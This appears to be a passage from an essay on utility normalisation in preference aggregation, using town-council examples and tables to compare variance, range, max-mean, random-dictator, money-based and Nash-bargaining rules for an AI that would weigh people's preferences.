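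Most voters therefore seem to have missed or ignored an easy but small gain. Nobody measured their true preferences, so we can't tell from the results how honest they were. They also had little reason to vote strategically. A specialist in voting methods who was sceptical of quadratic voting argued that people vote strategically mostly when there are factions, and that quadratic voting is no better than other methods at resisting factions that coordinate. He still thought LessWrong was close to the ideal place to try it, because its users were engaged, mathematically minded and not very divided.

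In a harder test, from politics, Casella (2019) used data from two samples of Californians on four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot to simulate 10,000 sets of elections per sample. Quadratic voting produced higher average welfare than majority voting. It also did better on average than storable votes, a system in which people can save votes from one decision for another, but quadratic voting more often let a minority win when the majority had more at stake overall. These results held under several plausible rules of thumb for casting votes. But each initiative was a yes-or-no question, so voters could not falsely place a rival below a third option, as Tessa did.

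## Would another way of rescaling do better?

Range normalisation, the best-known alternative to variance normalisation, gives Bob the same gap between his best and worst options as everyone else. Two neighbours who prefer the library can therefore outweigh him, no matter how many uses the council lists.

Range normalisation is also much less vulnerable to people who want humanity as a whole to fare badly. Under variance normalisation, about 90,000 of these haters could turn the sum against eight billion self-interested people with uncorrelated interests. Under range normalisation, the haters would have to outnumber everyone else, provided the options include worlds where everyone does as well as possible and worlds where everyone does as badly as possible. The total of people's interests then has eight billion times the range of one person's, so each hater subtracts only one eight-billionth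 from the weight on each person's interests.

### People whose extremes are rare

The drawback appears in ordinary decisions, as it did when Sophie had to weigh a lie against her family. Suppose Gwen adores one of the town's hundred uses and dreads another, rating them 1 and 0, and rates 49 of the rest at 0.55 and 49 at 0.45. Between any two of those ordinary uses, her ratings differ by at most 0.1. A neighbour who likes half of all the uses and dislikes the other half has a gap of 1 between a use she likes and one she dislikes, so it takes ten people like Gwen to balance her. Under variance normalisation, the gaps become 1.16 for Gwen and 2 for the neighbour, so two people like Gwen outweigh her.

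Most people are probably like Gwen, since few of their decisions involve the best or worst thing that could happen to them. If the list covers everything a powerful AI might do, it includes torture, and the difference between a pool and a library is a tiny part of nearly everyone's range. Only residents who find getting the building they don't want as bad as torture have full influence on that choice.

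Copying existing options doesn't affect range normalisation, but adding an option that extends someone's range can change the winner. Ursula's utilities for the bare plot, the pool and the library were 0, 1 and 3, and Victor's were 0, 2 and 1. With both lists rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the library beats the pool by 1.5 to 1.33. Now someone proposes an observatory, which is worth 6 to Ursula and 0 to Victor. Ursula's rescaled gap between the library and the pool halves, and the pool beats the library by 1.17 to 1. The observatory also gets 1, so adding it changes the winner even though it loses. Variance normalisation makes the same switch. Karni and Weymark, who defend range normalisation, acknowledge that adding an option can reverse a ranking in this way and call it arguably unsatisfactory.

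### The axioms for relative utilitarianism

Economists have proved several times that relative utilitarianism, the sum of range-normalised utilities, is the only rule that meets some list of conditions. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from Arrow's conditions, which no acceptable rule can satisfy together. Their summary opens by quoting a remark that any comparison of people based only on their preferences must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, to judge whether Ursula's preference for the library is stronger than Victor's for the pool, the council has to see how each of them ranks the two buildings against something else, such as the bare plot. So Dhillon and Mertens weaken that condition, mainly by letting society respond to how intense people's preferences are, and relative utilitarianism is then the only rule left.

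Börgers and Choo give a simpler version with four axioms. They concern the rates of exchange between people that a planner's choices reveal.

- The Pareto axiom requires society to prefer one gamble to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.
- Separability requires the rate between two people to depend only on their own preferences. It forbids giving someone extra weight because nobody shares her views, as a council might do to protect minorities.
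- Invariance concerns an option that everybody regards as equivalent to some lottery between two others. If one person changes her mind about which lottery that is, the rates must stay the same.
- Anonymity requires the planner to treat everyone symmetrically.

The Pareto axiom and separability together imply that society uses a weighted sum of range-normalised utilities, in which each person's weight depends only on her own preferences. Invariance makes each weight a constant, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

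Variance normalisation satisfies every axiom except invariance. Suppose the town can build a pool or a library, and the library can be red, blue or green. Only Ivy cares about the colour. She values the red library at 1, the green one at 0, and the blue one and the pool at 0.5 each. Her standard deviation is 0.354, so the gap between red and green is 2.83 after rescaling. If her value for blue rises to 0.9, her standard deviation rises to 0.394 and the rescaled gap falls to 2.54. She loses a tenth of her influence on the choice between red and green, although her own values for those two haven't changed.

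The answer therefore depends mainly on whether to accept invariance. Börgers and Choo report that Dhillon and Mertens defend it by pointing out that Ivy's change of mind does not change the possible combinations of expected utility. The town could already have given her anything between 0 and 1, without making anyone else worse off, by tossing a suitably weighted coin to choose between red and green. Someone persuaded by the voting argument for variance normalisation can reply that blue is a separate option that may end up in a close contest, and that how much Ivy has at stake in such contests depends on where she ranks it.

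Börgers and Choo offer their axioms as a way to interpret a planner's choices. They do not argue that society ought to obey the axioms, and they set aside whether real planners choose like this. Their construction requires that no two people have exactly the same preferences and that there are more than six times as many options as people, so the town's hundred uses would be enough for at most sixteen residents.

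Dhillon's *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995) had relied on a stronger condition than separability. As Börgers and Choo describe it, the council must get the same result if it first combines some residents' preferences and then treats those residents as one person. Börgers and Choo found errors in her published proof. According to Karni and Weymark, nobody had settled by 2024 whether her result is correct.

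Karni and Weymark's proof depends on measuring preference strength on the zero-one scale. They defend this measure as natural and easy to compute with, but admit that their arguments for it are contentious. Those arguments give reasons to prefer utilities derived from gambles to, say, the square roots of those utilities, but variance-normalised utilities are also derived from gambles.

Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, shows that treating all people alike and all options alike does not settle how to rescale people's utilities. He also requires a rule to respect unanimous preferences, and if two groups would each accept some of the same options, the groups together must choose exactly those. With two further conditions, one of which links the number of people on each side to the gambles they would accept, he proves that the rule must add up utilities derived from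 gambles. Several ways of choosing the unit satisfy all these conditions, including those used by relative utilitarianism and by variance normalisation with equal weights on the options. Another gives each person a range equal to the number of levels in her ranking of the options, so that people who draw finer distinctions count for more.

### The trade-off between Bob and Gwen

Range and variance normalisation fail in opposite directions, and a single family of rules runs from one to the other. Each rule equalises a function's distance from indifference, measured as

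dₚ(u) = the smallest value, over all constants c, of [(1/n) Σ |u(x) − c|ᵖ]^(1/p).

As in the geometric argument, p = 1 gives MADAM normalisation, p = 2 gives variance normalisation, and range normalisation is the limit as p goes to infinity.

A two-level preference is at a distance of 1/2 from indifference for every p, so its gap is always 2. Bob's gap is never less than 2, and is about n^(1/p) when the list is long. The table's second and third columns show how many two-level opponents Bob can match, and the fourth shows how many people like Gwen it takes to balance one two-level neighbour in an ordinary contest.

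| p | Bob's opponents, 100 options | Bob's opponents, a million options | People like Gwen | Best ballot for a voter whose true utilities are 100, 70, 50, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MADAM) | 50 | 500,000 | 1.2 | 100, 100, 100, 0 |
| 2 (variance) | 5 | 500 | 1.7 | 100, 70, 50, 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 16 | 3.8 | 100, 85, 28, 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 100, 94, 12, 0 |
| No limit (range) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100, 100, 0, 0 |

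A higher p scales a person's function down more for placing any option far from the rest. This restrains Bob, whose influence comes from doing that. But Gwen also has two options far from the rest, and they reduce her influence over the other options even when neither of the two is at stake. No value of p can help with both problems, because the rule depends only on the shape of a person's function and not on which contest will be close.

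The last column gives one reason to choose p = 2. Suppose a voter thinks that every pair of options is equally likely to be the close contest. Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, shows that she should report each option's distance from her mean raised to the power 1/(p − 1), keeping its sign. That power equals 1 only when p = 2, so only then is honest reporting always her best strategy. With a higher p, she should exaggerate her mild preferences, and as p grows, her best report approaches an approval ballot. With a lower p, she should play them down. At p = 1, she should pretend to care only about the option furthest from her mean, so MADAM normalisation encourages people to imitate Bob or the woman who dreads one option.

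### Measuring from a random choice

Max-mean normalisation rescales utilities so that the gap between a person's highest utility and her average utility is the same for everyone. Her average is the utility she would expect if somebody chose an option at random, so everyone gains the same amount from getting her favourite option instead of a random one. This gain is also the most utility she would give up to learn her own preferences if she did not know them.

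Bob does badly under this rule. With a hundred uses, his gap is 100/99, about half a neighbour's gap of 2. But someone who dreads only the sundial has an average of 0.99 and a highest value of 1, so her gap is 100 and she can block the sundial against 49 neighbours. The result is far worse if ordinary people like only one option in a million and one person dreads exactly those options. Her gap is a million and theirs are barely above 1, so she can deny almost a million people everything they want, whereas under variance normalisation she would offset only one of them.

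Max-mean normalisation also gives people a reason to lie. If every pair of options is equally likely to be in a close race for first place, a person does best by claiming to dread their least favourite option and to like all the others equally. If everyone does this, the option that the fewest people rank last wins.

The random choice is a problem because it depends on how one counts options. With the original three uses, the library beats the pool by 2.8 to 2.6. If the council lists the pool twice, in two colours that nobody cares about, the pool wins by 3.24 to 3.05. If choosing the pool leads to twenty later decisions, it is unclear whether the pool should count as one option or many. A random choice also includes options that nobody would seriously consider, and these affect everyone's average.

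One proposed remedy is to replace the random option with a random dictator, a randomly chosen resident who gets her favourite option. Each person's unit is then the difference between the utility she would expect from this draw and the utility she would get from her own favourite. Copies of an option no longer matter, and neither do options that nobody wants. Bob has no more influence than anyone else with a two-level preference.

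The council can choose a compromise that no random dictator would, because the draw of a dictator only sets the units and the council still adds up the rescaled utilities. Suppose each of a hundred residents has a different favourite building, values a park half as much as that favourite, and finds everything else worthless. The draw never produces the park, but every resident gets the same unit, so the park's total beats each building's by 50 to 1.

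A worse problem is that the method counts the size of a majority twice. Suppose nine residents want the library and one wants the pool, and nobody cares about anything else. The draw gives the nine what they want 90% of the time, so on average each is only 0.1 below their best outcome, and rescaling gives each a gap of 10 between the library and the pool. The tenth resident has a gap of 1.11. The library wins by 90 to 1.11, a ratio of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Each of the nine gets more weight because the others agree, and the council then adds up all nine of their rescaled utilities.

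The result would be the same if the nine were almost indifferent between the two buildings. If the pool were worth 0.95 to them and the library 1, they would be only 0.005 below their best, and rescaling would increase the 0.05 gap between the buildings to 10. Range normalisation over the hundred uses would choose the pool, by 9.55 to 9.

In the extreme case, a person's unit is zero. Suppose a hundred residents have different favourites but all value the sundial at 0.9, and one more resident dreads the sundial and likes everything else equally. The sundial is nobody's favourite, so the draw always gives her one of her best options, and her distance is zero. Dividing by zero gives her objection unlimited weight, so she can veto an option that suits everyone else.

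The draw also lets spiteful people reduce someone else's influence, as it did in the parliament of delegates. Suppose Alice is one of ten people, and values her own favourite at 1 and the others' favourites at 0.5. The draw's expected value to her is 0.45 below her best outcome. If one of the others instead wants to put her through something she values at −100, the gap grows to 10.5, and her influence on every ordinary question falls by a factor of 23.

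### Setting the unit with money

The rules so far take a person's unit from the options themselves. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, take it from a fixed point outside them. They consider how to distribute a single good, consumption, among people who differ in how much they dislike risk. They rescale everyone's utility function so that it has the same level and the same slope at the poverty line. An extra pound then counts equally for everybody who is exactly at the line. (The level matters only when a policy changes who exists.)

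They developed this rule because the zero-one rule can favour the wrong person. For example, if x is consumption as a multiple of the poverty line, suppose Rosa's utility is √x and Sam's is x^0.9, so Rosa is the more cautious. Both functions run from 0 at no consumption to 1 at the line. Rosa lives on 0.9 and Sam on 1.1. At those levels, her function has a slope of 0.53 and his has a slope of 0.89, so a little extra money counts 1.7 times as much for Sam as for Rosa, although she is poor and he is not. If both functions are rescaled to have a slope of 1 at the line, the slopes at Rosa's and Sam's consumption levels become 1.05 and 0.99, so extra money counts slightly more for Rosa.

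Under this rule, anyone below the line has priority over anyone above it, as long as everyone dislikes risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber also show that the rule counts a population as worse off if its members are more cautious, even when the risks they face are the same. They think their rule deserves consideration, but they don't claim it is unquestionably the best.

A town could adapt the idea by dividing each resident's utilities by the value she would put on a little extra money at the poverty line. Padding the list of options would then have no effect. Lena, who has ten times as much at stake in every decision as her neighbour, would count ten times as much if money is worth the same to both. But if Bob cares only about the sundial, money is worth nothing to him, and dividing by zero gives him unlimited influence. Even if he cared slightly about money, he could outweigh the whole town. The adapted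 rule also depends on honest answers about money, since anyone who pretends not to care about it gains influence over everything else.

### Multiplying instead of adding

John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, from 1950, needs no unit. It picks the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where dᵢ is the utility that person i gets if the group fails to agree. If Victor multiplies his utilities by 1000, every product grows a thousandfold and the winner stays the same. With the bare plot as the fallback, the pool scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the library 3 × 1 = 3, so the town builds the library. Adding or removing a losing option changes nothing as long as the fallback stays the same.

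If the town can use lotteries, Nash's solution gives Bob a chance of getting the sundial equal to his share of the population. Suppose five neighbours want the library and find the sundial no better than the bare plot. If Bob gets the sundial with probability q, the product is q(1 − q)⁵, which is highest at q = 1/6. Against eight billion opponents, his chance would be one in eight billion and one. But Nash's solution then ranks the lottery strictly above both of its prizes, which violates independence, so anyone who adds utilities because of Harsanyi's theorem cannot accept it. Without lotteries, every product is zero, since no option benefits both Bob and his neighbours.

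The solution also depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose Victor can credibly threaten to dump waste on the plot if they fail to agree, which would be worth −10 to Ursula and 0 to him. The pool now scores 11 × 2 = 22 and the library 13 × 1 = 13, so his threat gets him the pool. He could also get the pool by falsely claiming that the library is no better for him than the bare plot, which would reduce the library's product to zero.

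Spite gives a person even more power. Nash's solution allows only options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, so a single resident who likes the plot best when it is bare can stop the town from building anything. If the fallback for an AI serving humanity is the world as it is, one person who hates to see others do better can block every improvement. The designers could leave such people out of the bargain, but then not everyone would have an equal say.

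### Why computer scientists normalise

Normalised utilities are standard in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and fair division. Researchers often assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, as in Sen's alternative to the zero-one rule. Aziz's *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* collects their reasons. The assumption removes arbitrary units, gives each voter the equivalent of one vote to spread over the options, and stops people from gaining by multiplying all their numbers.

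Another reason, which Aziz calls somewhat "self-serving", is that the assumption makes theorems possible. Researchers measure a voting rule by its distortion, the worst possible ratio between the highest total utility available and the total that the rule achieves. Suppose one voter ranks A first, another ranks B first, and the rule uses only these rankings. If it picks B, the first voter might value A a million times as much as the second values B, so the distortion is at least a million. If each voter's utilities must add up to 1, the worst case is that the first voter values A at 1 and B at 0, while the second values each at about 0.5. The totals are then about 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the distortion is about 3.

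Aziz shows that such results mean something even to people who reject comparisons of utility between people. If an outcome achieves half of the highest possible normalised total, then no other outcome at least doubles everybody's utility and more than doubles somebody's, whatever units people use. This guarantee is weak, because an outcome that gives everything to one person can satisfy it. It also requires a fixed zero for each person's utility, such as the utility of receiving nothing. The proof works for any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer one normalisation to another. Aziz also notes that maximising the normalised sum can leave somebody worse off when there is more to share.

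### Patching variance normalisation

The designers of VarAI could keep variance normalisation and limit the damage, for example by capping the gap between anyone's best and worst options. With a cap of 10 standard deviations, Bob could match only five opponents with two-level preferences, however long the list. A faction that shared his preference would still win with just over a sixth of the population. The designers could lower the cap, but nobody's gap is below 2 standard deviations, so a cap of 2 would give everyone the same gap and turn the method into range normalisation.

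A cap also removes protection from people with a good claim to it. Greta, who depended on carers using the road at night, counted for about as much as ten neighbours under broad normalisation. With a cap of 5 on her gap, the three neighbours who want quiet outweigh her by 6 to 5.

The designers would also have to decide how to apply the cap. If they shrink a person's whole function, she loses influence on ordinary questions because of her extremes, as Gwen does under range normalisation. If they cut off only the extreme values, VarAI can go against a preference that everyone shares. Suppose everyone has a utility of 0 for a bad outcome, 1 for a decent one and 30 for a wonderful one. A gamble with a 10% chance of the wonderful outcome and a 90% chance of the bad one has an expected utility of 3 for each person, so they all prefer it to the decent outcome for certain. If VarAI treats the 30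 as a 5, it values the gamble at 0.5 and picks the decent outcome.

Another possible fix is to group similar options. If the designers sort all possible worlds into 10,000 classes of equal weight, Bob can match only 50 opponents, even if his whole class is as good to him as the exact world he wants. But whoever draws the boundaries decides which preferences count. If the classes distinguish buildings by purpose and size but not by access, the resident who uses a wheelchair seems indifferent to all of them and loses all influence. The designers could split a class whenever somebody cares about a difference within it, but then Bob could ask them to separate his world from the one with the misplaced pebble.

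### How the methods compare

The table gives numbers where the examples allow it. The columns for Bob and Gwen assume a hundred equally weighted options. The column for haters shows how many people who want humanity to fare badly it would take to turn the sum against eight billion others, whose interests are uncorrelated and who each find half of all options good. The last column assumes that people consider every close contest equally likely.

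| Method | Two-level opponents Bob can match | People like Gwen needed to balance one two-level neighbour | Haters needed | Can a copy of an option change the winner? | Does Lena count for more than a neighbour? | Is honesty the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5 | 1.7 | 90,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| MD | 25 | 1.4 | 100,000 | Yes | No | No |
| MADAM | 50 | 1.2 | 70,000 | Yes | No | No |
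| Range | 1 | 10 | 8 billion | No | No | No |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 10 | 8 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Random dictator | 1 at most | Depends on others' favourites | Depends on others' favourites | No | No | No |
| Value of money at the poverty line | No limit | Depends on the value of money | Depends on the value of money | No | Yes, if money is worth the same to both | No |
| Nash bargaining | Gets an equal chance if lotteries are possible | Depends on the fallback | One can block every change | No | No | No |
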